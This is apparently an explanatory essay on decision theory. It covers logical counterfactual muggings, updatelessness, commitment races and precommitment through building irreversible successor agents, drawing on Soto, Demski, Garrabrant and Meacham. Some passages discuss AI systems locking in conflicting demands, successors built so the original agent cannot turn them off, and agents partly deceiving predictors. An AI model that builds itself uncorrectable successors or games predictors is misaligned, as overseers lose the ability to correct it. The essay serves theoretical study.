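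How the agent learns about the commitment also matters. If it *sees* the other driver throw out the wheel, that is an observation, and a computation-updating agent can follow a policy of sometimes holding out anyway if it expects, under its prior, that this will deter enough drivers from trying. If it *deduces* that the other driver will hold out whatever the agent does, it acts on that result and yields. Negotiators usually learn of a commitment because the other side announces it, since a secret commitment can only influence someone who works it out. Many ordinary contests of nerve therefore resemble the mugging with a coin, which the computation-updating agent already handles updatelessly.

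### Keeping a harmless secret

Scott Garrabrant's hidden-card game is a milder, more everyday example. In the version Demski and Garrabrant use, with Alice and Bob, Alice hides a low card so that hiding a high one won't give her away, and nobody has to offer her a strange deal. Garrabrant remarks that, in a sense, Alice creates the counterfactual mugging herself by trying to be able to keep secrets.

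Bob loses money according to how inaccurate his estimate is, so it is in his interest to state his true probability. Suppose Alice always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability s. Bob's estimate for a hidden card is then 1/(2 − s), and on average Alice loses 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. At three values of s, the average losses are:

| Chance that Alice shows a low card | Alice loses | Bob loses |
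|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| ½ | 33⅓ cents | 16⅔ cents |
| 1 | 50 cents | 0 |

The losses always add up to 50 cents. Secrecy moves some of Alice's loss to Bob, as a successful commitment in Chicken moves a point from one driver to the other, but secrecy can't increase the total loss the way a crash does in Chicken.

People follow the same policy when they refuse to confirm or deny something harmless. If an employee says "no" when she isn't looking for another job and refuses to answer only when she is, her refusal reveals that she is looking. She can avoid this by always refusing to answer, even though on most days an honest "no" would serve her better.

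The computation-updating agent can keep this kind of secret because it learns which card it holds by observation. It can usually keep a secret that it has to calculate, too. Suppose a company calculates the lowest price it can accept from its wage bill and the cost of materials. Those costs would have been different in other universes to which its prior gives significant probability, so the company still has reason to keep a harmless figure private to protect itself in the universes where the figure would be damaging.

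Updating on computations causes trouble when the secret is purely mathematical. If a pseudorandom generator with a fixed starting value deals the card, and Alice calculates that it is low and updates on that, she will show it. If Bob understands her rule but can't calculate the card, he will therefore assume that a hidden card is high. Before the calculation, Alice would expect this rule to lose her an extra 25 cents. Ignoring the computation would clearly help her here, but very few secrets are like this one.

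### The request for an example

The defender wasn't convinced by Soto's appeal to bargaining. Soto had argued that even if all agents drew the same line between computing and observing, some might still exploit others that act on what they compute. He would gladly join a general agreement not to do this, but he doubted that agents with different priors would all arrive at one. The defender questioned why this mattered and asked for a bargaining example in which being updateless about logic is useful. The defender thought Soto's discussion of Chicken seemed to show the opposite, that being updateless "plausibly leads to terrible and unwanted decisions". Soto didn't give an example in the exchange. He was short of time, suggested talking in person, and said he might write up their conclusions later.

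The nearest thing to one comes from another reader of the post, who proposed holding out against a committed opponent just often enough to leave it worse off for committing. If you hold out with probability r, the opponent's expected payoff is 3 − 13r. With r slightly above 1/13, this is less than the 2 it would have got if both had yielded, so an opponent that can predict you has no reason to commit.

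If deterrence fails and your opponent commits anyway, you expect about 0.15 from this policy instead of the 1 you would get by yielding. The policy still does better on average than always yielding if it deters more than 11/24 (about 46%) of the opponents that would otherwise have committed. An agent that acts on everything it computes can't follow this policy once it has deduced that its opponent is committed, so being updateless about logic could help here.

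Soto asked why anyone should hold out after learning that the other driver will, unless they care about fairness for its own sake. He also warned that the opponent might have a more elaborate policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from the opponent's. And a policy of holding out can't deter an opponent that commits without considering you. The value of the example therefore depends on one's estimate of how many opponents would respond to the policy, and the example's payoffs are invented.

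*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) adds another possible harm, which is that agents may be under pressure to commit before they have thought of some important possibilities, including how their opponents understand fairness. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, originally offered a simple defence against an opponent's influence. An agent would avoid simulating the opponent until it had committed, which amounts to being updateless about one particular computation. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution keeps a slight overlap between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

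*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes another collision. Two AI systems each build a successor that must demand 60% of a disputed resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%.

The same agenda mentions a more useful kind of commitment for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party promises to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same rule. Without this commitment, a party that inspects the other's program and learns that it will cooperate gains by defecting, and an opponent that foresees this will defect too. If both parties are bound by the rule, both cooperate. Unlike in Chicken, everyone does better if everyone adopts the rule.

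This is probably closer to what the defender asked for, since a party benefits from not exploiting something it has computed. But it doesn't require an agent that is updateless about logic in general. An agent that updates on its computations can do just as well if it adopts the rule before working out what the other party will do.

None of this shows how common such cases are. Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program can do so by changing its code. Opponents might also find it harder to retaliate against a program's threats, and concern for reputation might restrain the program less. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. He mentions that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't bind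 him.

More intelligence wouldn't necessarily help either. Soto points out that beating a human at Go gets easier as a player improves, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't. Better bargainers may find better ways to cooperate, but they will also get better at exploiting each other. Even so, he thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. That is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his claim that equivalents of the mugging are the norm, unless most of them leave the agent only slightly worse off.

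## Committing in advance by building another agent

Suppose a logical counterfactual mugging is coming after all, and the agent hears about it on Monday, before it can calculate the digit. The defender of the computation-updating agent thought the agent could then protect itself with some precommitment mechanism, such as making another agent. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had used the same idea in 2012 for the opposite purpose. It argued that agents should be updateless about their own computations, using the example of an AI that writes a successor.

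### A program with one choice in it

The argument has five steps:

1. A precommitment fixes what one will do later, so one can model it as a task in which an AI writes a program, P, that will act in its place.
2. P will face the mugging. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
3. The only thing about P that affects the result is whether it pays when asked, so writing P amounts to supplying one bit.
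4. Supplying the bit "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, so an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will write a P that pays.

(The AI could also write a P that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Whether that would earn the reward depends on how the predictor works out what P would do with an even digit.)

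None of these steps requires the AI to be updateless. On Monday, a computation-updating agent hasn't calculated the digit, so it has nothing to update on. It compares the two versions of P using its current estimates, as it would compare any two bets, and writes the one that pays.

An agent could escape the argument by refusing to treat uncertainty about digits as probability. One participant in the discussion under the post would not be very surprised if the right treatment of such uncertainty were not completely Bayesian, since standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. Another replied that the even chance is consistent with what someone knows before doing the calculation. An agent that refused all such bets would still be turning down odds of a hundred to one on something it has no reason to think unlikely.

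The post and the defender both accept that a warned agent would build a payer. According to the post, a main selling point of the newer decision theories is that they remove the need for precommitment, so if Monday's agent would write a payer, a good decision rule should pay without being rewritten. The defender doesn't accept that demand, but grants that the computation-updating rule loses something in these games and holds that building a successor can recover part of the loss.

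Monday's agent might be able to rewrite itself completely, instead of writing one program for one game. It would then expect to do best by creating a successor that kept using Monday's probabilities for every fact not calculated by Monday, wherever someone's treatment of the successor depended on those facts. That successor is a logically updateless agent whose starting probabilities are Monday's.

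A commenter worried that such a date is arbitrary, and that two agents might fail to coordinate because they fixed their estimates at different times. For instance, two agents might agree to swap control of their universes if neither knew the digit, but the swap may fall through if one binds itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday, after calculating the digit. The reply was that an agent with a fixed date is at least consistent with itself from then on.

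Another commenter proposed that whenever an agent learns a mathematical fact, it should correct its list of possible worlds and pass the corrected list to a new copy of itself. This would also create a chain of successors, but the chain would behave just like the computation-updating agent. The copy in charge on Tuesday would know that the digit is even and would refuse to pay, so Monday's agent would not choose to start this chain before a mugging.

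### When it becomes too late

Let x be the agent's probability that the digit is even, in which case the predictor asks for money. Building a payer is then worth

(1 − x) × $10,000 − x × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100x

This is positive as long as x is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

| Probability that the digit is even | Value of building a payer | Does the agent build one? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$4,950 | Yes |
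| 98% | +$102 | Yes |
| 99.5% | −$49.50 | No |

So the agent can be fairly sure that it will lose and still want to commit. Suppose it uses a quick method that goes wrong one time in fifty, and gets "even". Its probability for "even" rises to 98%, and building a payer still gains it $102 on average. If it then runs an independent, equally reliable check and gets "even" again, the odds rise from 49 to 1 to 2,401 to 1, or a probability of 99.96%. Building a payer would now lose about $96 on average, so it is too late to commit.

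The limit depends on the stakes. It is about 99.9% for a game that offers $1,000,000 against $1,000, as in one comment on the 2012 post, and about 91% for Soto's $1,000 against $100. It is 50% for a bet at equal stakes, like most bets between people, so the agent stops wanting to commit as soon as it has any evidence that it will lose.

An agent that dislikes risk will stop sooner. Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023) sets out in detail the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, a payer is worth −$100 + (1 − x)² × $10,100. That is $2,425 at even odds, but negative once x passes about 90%.

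### How the plan can fail

This plan works only if the agent foresees the offer in time and the predictor judges the successor instead of the agent that built it. The successor must also be impossible to undo, and it must bring in more than it costs.

Suppose the agent calculates the digit on Monday out of curiosity and first hears about the game on Tuesday. On Sunday it would have valued an agent that pays at $4,950, but it didn't know it had any reason to build one. It could have covered this case on Sunday with a general instruction to pay in all such games, but it would have been committing without knowing which games the instruction would apply to.

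An agent that has known the digit from its first moment never had a chance to commit before learning it. Meacham discusses a similar case in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes. Even if this agent follows evidential decision theory and can bind itself, it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. Meacham doesn't count this against evidential decision theory, because the agent never expected to get rich by taking one box.

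One could object that, given the predictor's real chance of success, agents who take one box do better on average, whatever this particular agent believes. Meacham answers that if the agent doesn't know the chances, anyone who raises this objection is merely taking advantage of its ignorance. If it does know them, its initial beliefs don't match what it thinks the chances are, so it is no surprise that it does badly.

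By the same reasoning, an agent that was created knowing the digit is even loses nothing by refusing in the mugging, since no earlier version of it would have built an agent that pays. The objection about chances doesn't apply here, because an even digit of pi has no chance of being odd, and so the agent's certainty matches the chance.

Now suppose the predictor examined the agent last week, saw that it refuses once it has calculated the digit, and won't look again. A payer built on Monday is too late to earn the $10,000 but will still hand over $100 if the digit is even, so it is worth −$50 on average. If the predictor might have foreseen last week that the agent would build a payer, an evidential agent could treat building one as evidence of a favourable forecast. A causal agent would still have no reason to build one, because nothing it does on Monday can change last week's forecast.

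A predictor that looks only at the successor, and ignores how it came to exist, creates the opposite problem. The agent then does better to calculate the digit first and build a payer only if it is odd. This is worth $5,000 on average, $50 more than building a payer in ignorance, because the payer never has to pay. To prevent this, the predictor must work out what the agent *would have built* if the digit had been even. This is easy if the agent hadn't calculated the digit. No calculation of pi affected what it built, so it would have built the same payer, and it gets the reward. An agent that calculated first would have built a refuser, so it gets nothing. With this predictor, calculating before building costs the agent the whole $4,950.

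The philosopher Andreou notes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that precommitment devices can help by changing either the choice situation or the incentives. Nesov's contract changes the incentives, since an agent that has signed it can still refuse on Tuesday but no longer wants to. A successor changes the situation, because the original agent no longer makes the choice, but even a successor built in time may not stay in control.

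Meacham similarly distinguishes two ways an agent might bind itself. It might have an extra act that takes it straight to the outcome of a whole plan, skipping the choices in between, or it might keep those choices but have the willpower to follow its plan. He points out that willpower doesn't help an agent that always obeys a standard decision theory, because the agent would already follow any plan that agrees with the theory and would have to disobey the theory to follow one that conflicts with it.

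Building a successor therefore works only if it takes the choice away from the computation-updating agent. If the original agent can still turn the successor off on Tuesday, it will calculate the digit and do so if the digit is even. A good predictor will foresee this, so the agent will gain nothing by building the successor.

The successor could also undo the commitment if it can rewrite its own code. Suppose P is programmed to pay but otherwise follows the computation-updating rule. Once it calculates that the digit is even, it will replace itself with a program that keeps the money. To prevent this, the builder must either stop P from changing itself or give it a rule under which paying is still the right choice after the calculation.

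The commitment needn't be completely secure. If the original agent has a 10% chance of regaining control in time to refuse, and the predictor can foresee whether it will, the payer is still worth 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455.

A device that costs c dollars is worth buying only if x is below (10,000 − c)/10,100. If it costs $200, the limit falls from 99% to about 97%, so an agent whose x is 98% no longer buys it. If it costs $5,000, it isn't worth buying even when x is 50%.

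Someone might also penalize the agent for committing. A reader of the 2012 post asked whether there was a proof that adding a chance to precommit always improves an agent's prospects, and was told no, because the universe might punish agents for precommitting. The reader then wondered whether a proof existed for cases without such punishment, but nobody supplied one. Another participant thought that doing what one would have precommitted to do was much better than other strategies, "even if it's not provably ideal".

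### The evidential agent's use of devices

The defender compared the computation-updating agent to an evidential agent in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems. If the predictor is perfect, the evidential agent wins $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 by committing to take only one box before it looks into the boxes.

Meacham describes another case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which an evidential agent loses money because it is told something true. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

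Whether the evidential agent hears that it will win or lose its bet, it prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. The evidential agent could do equally well by committing to bet on the Yankees before the predictor speaks.

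The computation-updating agent needs no device in either case, because the contents of a transparent box and the predictor's announcement are both observations. It needs a device only against facts that it calculates, so it needs devices less often than an evidential agent.

But a computation-updating agent may find it harder to use a commitment device in time. An evidential agent can keep its eyes closed until it has committed, while a computation-updating agent has to avoid certain thoughts, even though it must think about the game to see that committing is worthwhile. This is manageable when the game depends on a distant digit of pi, because the agent can understand the rules without calculating the digit. It is harder in Chicken, because working out whether to commit may already reveal that the other driver won't swerve.

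### Keeping a plan without a device

A sophisticated agent, which plans around its own later choices, will pay on Tuesday only if it has a device. A *resolute* agent, in the sense of the philosopher Edward McClennen, adopts a plan and later carries it out because it adopted it. If a commitment device costs $200, the two compare as follows at even odds:

| | Value on Monday | Result if the digit is even |
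|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated agent with no device available | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated agent that buys the device | +$4,750 | −$300 |
| Resolute agent | +$4,950 | −$100 |

A computation-updating agent that builds a successor is in the middle row. The resolute agent is $200 better off whether the digit is odd or even.

It is harder to explain why the resolute agent should pay on Tuesday, when it would rather keep the money. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, a Kantian study, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolution when being resolute gives the best outcome for the two of them together.

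This is plausible for someone who resolves to save for old age, since the later self also benefits. It is less convincing in the mugging. When the digit is even, Tuesday's agent would rather lose $100 by keeping its resolution than $300 by owning a device, but it would lose nothing if it broke the resolution. The resolution benefits the agent only if the digit is odd, and Tuesday's agent already knows the digit is even.

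A resolute agent must already have made its resolution, so hearing about the game too late is a problem for it, just as it is for an agent that builds a successor. Meacham points out that his cohesive decision theory doesn't require willpower, plans or foresight. The agent only has to work out which policy its initial beliefs favour, and it can do that after the offer arrives.

### Whether needing a device is a fault

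Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that needing a commitment device is not a fault in a decision theory, and based their case partly on a puzzle about an apple. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so whatever she does about the others, she does better to take each piece she is offered. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

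Meacham compares their defence to one that others have offered for causal decision theory in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who is very good at predicting him, has already made an appointment in one of them. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to think the other would be safer. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin. This helps only if Death can't predict the coin, in which case the man's chance of surviving rises from almost zero to one half. Meacham concludes that the coin gives the man a different problem, so we learn nothing from it about how good causal decision theory's advice is when he has no coin, and he says the same about binding.

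This applies directly to the defender's patch. To let the agent build a successor, the defender has to add a warning, time to build, and a predictor that will inspect the successor. The game in which the agent first hears of the offer after calculating the digit has none of these, and that is the game where the computation-updating rule does worst, judged by its own earlier estimate.

Meacham does accept the weaker principle that if *no* decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular rule. He thinks this doesn't help standard decision theory, because cohesive decision theory avoids the bad results without binding.

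For the logical mugging, however, cohesive decision theory may not be an alternative. It uses the agent's initial probabilities, and Meacham represents beliefs by an ordinary probability function over possibilities. If those possibilities are all logically consistent, an even digit is even in every one of them. The initial probability that it is odd is then zero, as if the agent had known the digit from the start, so an agent that follows cohesive decision theory refuses to pay.

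An agent can pay without a device only if its initial probabilities leave parts of arithmetic open. The 2012 post ends with the question of what a formal account of such probabilities could look like, and the later proposal based on proof length has trouble with counterexamples. Adding "pay in logical counterfactual muggings" to an agent's instructions would handle that one game without providing a general theory of choice. Until somebody produces a workable theory on which agents pay, the weaker principle gives the defender a partial excuse.

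### Rules that would choose themselves

A separate objection is that Monday's agent doesn't want to keep its own decision rule. In a 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a rule for a sequence of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply the rule to that choice. A rule that doesn't choose itself is self-undermining, as the computation-updating rule is on Monday.

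Pettigrew gives two reasons for caring about this. The first is about how to judge a decision theory by its results. Bad performance in one situation isn't usually a reason to give up a tool, since it may do well enough in others to make up for it. But weighing situations against each other already requires a decision theory, so Pettigrew weighs them by each theory's own standards and checks whether the theory selects itself.

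This seems to favour the defender, who thinks muggings are too rare to matter, but rarity alone can't make the computation-updating rule self-recommending. An amended rule could be identical except that it pays in muggings over digits the agent hasn't calculated by Monday. If the agent expects such a mugging with a probability of one in a million, the amended rule is better by $4,950/1,000,000, or about half a cent, and the agent will switch if the amendment costs less than that to write. If muggings were rarer, the advantage would be smaller but still positive.

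Pettigrew also argues that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. Suppose it is correct about which choices are rational. One of its verdicts is that using it is irrational, so that verdict must be correct too. But it can't be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right answer. (Passing the test doesn't prove much, as Pettigrew acknowledges. A theory that permits every choice also permits choosing itself.)

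Ordinary expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test. In each problem, the option it picks has at least as high an expected value as any rival theory's pick, so it does at least as well on average across all the problems the agent might face. The proof assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses. That assumption fails in the mugging, where the $10,000 depends on what kind of agent the predictor faces. A rule that picks the best act on every occasion can then earn less than a rule that sometimes picks a worse one.

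Pettigrew leaves open whether causal and evidential decision theory pass. Meacham argues that both fail, evidential theory because of the transparent boxes and causal theory because of Satan's apple. He grants that both pass if one considers only agents that can bind themselves.

The defender could reply to Pettigrew's argument about correctness. Pettigrew sets aside theories that are too demanding to follow, and concludes that it can never be irrational for an *ideal* agent to use the correct theory. If an ideal agent has unlimited computing power, it knows every digit of pi from the start. It refuses in the mugging and doesn't want to be a different kind of agent. Monday's agent wants to change its rule only because its computing power is limited. That limit gives it a good reason to build a payer, but it doesn't follow that refusing on Tuesday is a mistake.

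The defender could also appeal to one of Meacham's exceptions, but it doesn't seem to cover this case. Meacham excuses a rule that fails to recommend itself to an agent whose beliefs won't update in the standard way, and an agent that learns by calculating is arguably one of these. But he has in mind agents that expect to choose with faulty beliefs, for instance because they will forget something. Monday's agent wants to take the decision away from Tuesday's agent even though it expects Tuesday's agent to know more about pi.

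A participant in the 2012 discussion separated two questions, and the distinction helps to explain why the same argument can support both sides. The first is "what kind of AI should I write?", and the participant thought a fixed logical prior was very likely the right answer. The second, which Wei Dai was asking, is "what decision theory should I be following?", and the participant thought it was much harder. The defender can accept that the agent should write an agent that pays on Monday, and still hold that if it reaches Tuesday without having done so and finds that the digit is even, it should keep its $100.

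## Choosing a commitment well while still ignorant

When somebody announces a single mugging in advance, the agent only has to make one easy yes-or-no choice on Monday. Preparing for unannounced muggings is harder. The agent could bind itself with a general instruction, such as "pay in every logical mugging, even if you have calculated the digit by then", which would cover offers it hasn't imagined.

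A general instruction can also be expensive. If frauds who only bring up even digits outnumber honest predictors by a hundred to one, an agent with this instruction loses $10,000 to frauds for every $4,950 it expects to gain from an honest predictor. To word the instruction well, the agent would need to know who makes such offers, so it has a reason to think before committing. But the longer it thinks, the more digits it may calculate, and once it knows that a digit is even, it no longer wants to commit to paying on that digit.

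Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises for the procedure it uses to decide. Suppose the procedure takes account of everything the agent knows. On Tuesday, the agent knows the digit is even and finds that using this fact saves $100, so it uses the fact and refuses to pay. A predictor that foresees this gives the agent nothing when the digit is odd. If the procedure instead ignores what the agent has learned, the agent keeps the advantage of being committed, but it relies on the beliefs it had before it learned anything, which may have been poor.

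Soto used this argument against the defender's plan to build another agent. Soto said that an agent that has to choose a precommitment before it has thought much about anything might choose a bad one. The defender replied that precommitment was only a patch for some situations. The defender was willing to lose some value in the others and accept a decision theory that lacks some desirable properties.

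That position is consistent, but how much the agent loses depends on how well it can choose general commitments. If it can prepare only for announced games, then by its earlier estimate it loses the full $4,950 in every unannounced one.

Soto's regress shows only that an agent can't let a fact influence its choice of policy and still benefit from ignoring that fact, not that the agent must be ignorant of everything else. Monday's agent can know a great deal about predictors and frauds without knowing the digit.

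### Handing control to a stronger agent

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why it is much harder to be updateless about computations than about observations. An agent that will see three coin tosses before deciding whether to pay can write its policy as a list of eight answers, one for each possible sequence. Its later self can then look up the answer without having to think.

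This works because the usual models of updateless agents assume the agent knows all of logic from the start and gains only observations over time. Garrabrant says one can treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent, with all the later ones blindly following its policy.

An agent that learns by calculating gets smarter. If its early self wanted to list a separate answer for every possible pattern of odd and even digits in the next thousand digits of pi, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰¹. It would also need instructions for theorems it can't yet understand. It can't write such a list, so it has to choose a complicated program to run instead, without being able to work out everything the program will do.

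Robust delegation is Garrabrant's name for the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what it wants. The limited agent is usually a person and the powerful one an AI, but here they are earlier and later versions of the same agent. He argues that avoiding conflict between the two requires a single centre of control that governs the agent at all times. It must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the late agent must keep serving it despite being far more capable.

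Someone who writes a program for one announced mugging understands the only choice that matters, but someone who builds a general-purpose successor has to trust it in situations they can't foresee.

Demski describes a related difficulty in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. His imaginary critic claims that an agent that trusts its future beliefs can treat them as another observation and plan a response to each possible version. Demski answers that considering all those versions would require the agent to fit its future beliefs inside its present ones, which may be impossible if the future beliefs are at least as large.

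The agent may not need a plan for every belief. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot from a policy that depends on only a few key beliefs, though it leaves open how small a sensible policy should be. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the policy's only input might be the probability that the other player will cooperate.

### Choosing a program instead of an answer

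*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* proposed a way for an ignorant agent to choose a program four years before Garrabrant's post. The proposal, called UDT1.5, starts from the notes' weighted collection of possibly inconsistent theories, such as one in which the billionth digit of pi is even and one in which it is odd.

The workshop's first attempt at such a collection failed. It built each theory by adding one axiom at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. The procedure could get stuck at a statement where adding either the statement or its negation produced a short contradiction. The later version avoids this by accepting inconsistent theories and weighting the proofs inside each one by length.

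Suppose someone offers an ordinary bet that pays $12 if the digit is even and loses $10 if it is odd. An agent that gives the two theories equal weight still accepts without calculating the digit, because it values accepting at ½ × $12 − ½ × $10 = $1. It would do much better to calculate the digit and accept only if it is even.

UDT1.5 solves this by borrowing an idea from Wei Dai. The agent compares programs it could run, instead of comparing the answers "yes" and "no". Ignoring the cost of calculation, three programs have these values at even odds:

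| Program | Ordinary bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes without calculating | +$1 | +$4,950 |
| Say no without calculating | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, then say yes only if that gains money now | +$6 | $0 |

The agent runs the third program when someone offers the bet and the first when the predictor asks for money. It can also choose in advance a single program that takes the offer as an input and treats the two cases differently. The agent uses the weighted proofs from all the theories to estimate what each program would earn.

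This is the behaviour the workshop wanted, but the notes only claim it for an agent with a "suitable prior". They don't explain how to choose the weights. If the agent gave 99.5% of the weight to "even", it would refuse in the mugging. The method also inherits the trouble with short proofs that lead to the wrong answer. (The name includes "1.5" to avoid using up a whole version number on an idea that might turn out to be wrong.)

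The agent must also be uncertain about the right thing. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that was uncertain about which logical theory it was in, when it needed to be uncertain about the results of computations. Consistent theories that include ordinary arithmetic can disagree about many statements, but they all agree on the billionth digit of pi. UDT1.5 avoids this mistake by giving weight to a theory in which the digit is wrong.

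### Thinking briefly and then committing

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor, the betting market whose prices serve as probabilities. The market runs for n steps in total, but the agent commits after a smaller number of steps, f(n):

1. It runs the market for f(n) steps.
2. It uses the prices at that point to estimate how well each available policy would do, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes the market's *later* prices as input and returns an action.
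3. It runs the market for the remaining steps, feeds the final prices into the chosen policy, and does what the policy prescribes.

The agent can therefore use what it learns later, but only in the way its early self chose. For an ordinary bet, the early market picks a policy that takes whichever side the later prices favour. For the mugging, it picks a policy that pays, if calculating the digit takes more than f(n) steps.

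Suppose n is 1,000,000 and f(n) is the square root of n, so the agent commits after 1,000 steps. If the digit takes 5,000 steps to calculate, the agent is still ignorant of it and commits to paying. If the digit takes 500 steps, the agent already knows it and refuses when it is even. With a slower-growing f, such as the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent would commit after about 20 steps and pay here as well. But by then it may have learned so little that its choice of policy is senseless. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay on easier digits must also take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls the method a "dirty trick", and it gives no guidance on how to choose f.

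*Two Types of Updatelessness* illustrates the difficulty by asking how many tests of primality an agent should use in a mugging about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits and looks random. The predictor asks for $100 if it is composite, and gives a payer $10,000 if it is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, and each small factor the agent rules out raises the odds:

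| What the agent knows when it commits | Chance of a prime | Value of committing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number's length | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | about 1 in 77 | +$32 |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | about 1 in 61 | +$65 |

So an agent that stops after the first test declines to commit, while one that stops after the second test commits. If any test finds a factor, the value falls to −$100. None of these stopping points is obviously right.

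When f grows at a suitable rate, policy selection does well in several other puzzles. In Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor is slower than the agent, the agent can commit to taking one box before it has worked out the predictor's forecast. If the predictor fills the large box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and expect nearly $1,000,050.

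An agent that uses policy selection also refuses some demands that a careless general instruction might lead it to meet. In XOR blackmail, a perfect predictor sends a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and the letter asks for $1,000. An agent that pays gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, and loses $990 on average. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the disaster has happened. Paying doesn't change the chance of disaster, so the early market chooses a policy of refusing.

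Sometimes, however, the agent would have to commit extremely early. For example, a builder might examine an agent's program and run it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never have existed. It will see a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If it starts with axioms about itself, or with any sense data, it may already be too late to commit.

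The researcher Richard Ngo asked why not add another stage, in which an even earlier market decides how the early market should choose. Demski thought it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. Soto answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to a chooser that knows very little. Somebody still has to decide how fast f should grow.

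There is also a puzzle, called Troll Bridge, that policy selection fails however slowly f grows, as long as it keeps growing. An agent that learns from experience must sometimes try options it thinks are bad, as an experiment. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but not if it crosses deliberately. The agent should therefore cross deliberately, but Demski gives a sketch of a proof that it won't:

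1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Then it never crosses deliberately. If it crosses, it must be experimenting, so the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can prove X itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and stays off the bridge.

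Demski was fairly sure, though he had not checked every detail, that even an agent that starts out believing it can cross safely will stop crossing once its early market is powerful enough to find this proof. In this case, thinking longer before committing makes the commitment worse.

### Revising a commitment when a new idea appears

Demski's agent can't reconsider its policy after choosing it, whatever it learns. A clever policy might imitate better ones, but Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self.

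In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin discuss a committed agent that thinks of a possibility it had never considered. They call this awareness growth and distinguish it from ordinary updating, in which an agent learns more about possibilities that already had a probability. Calculating a digit is ordinary updating, because the agent learns which of two such possibilities is true. But when an agent first hears of fraudulent predictors, it must add a possibility that its prior left out.

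A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores any possibility it thinks of after committing and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the start, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. Suppose an agent commits on Monday to paying in muggings and thinks of frauds only on Wednesday. If it decides it should have expected ten frauds for every honest predictor, it keeps paying, because $4,950 is more than ten losses of $100. If it decides it should have expected a hundred, it stops.

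Reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for correcting the prior, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities the same. An agent that gave 50% each to "honest predictor, odd digit" and "honest predictor, even digit" might, after thinking of frauds, give them 20% and the other two 40% each. Some philosophers object that the new idea can be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case the ratios should change.

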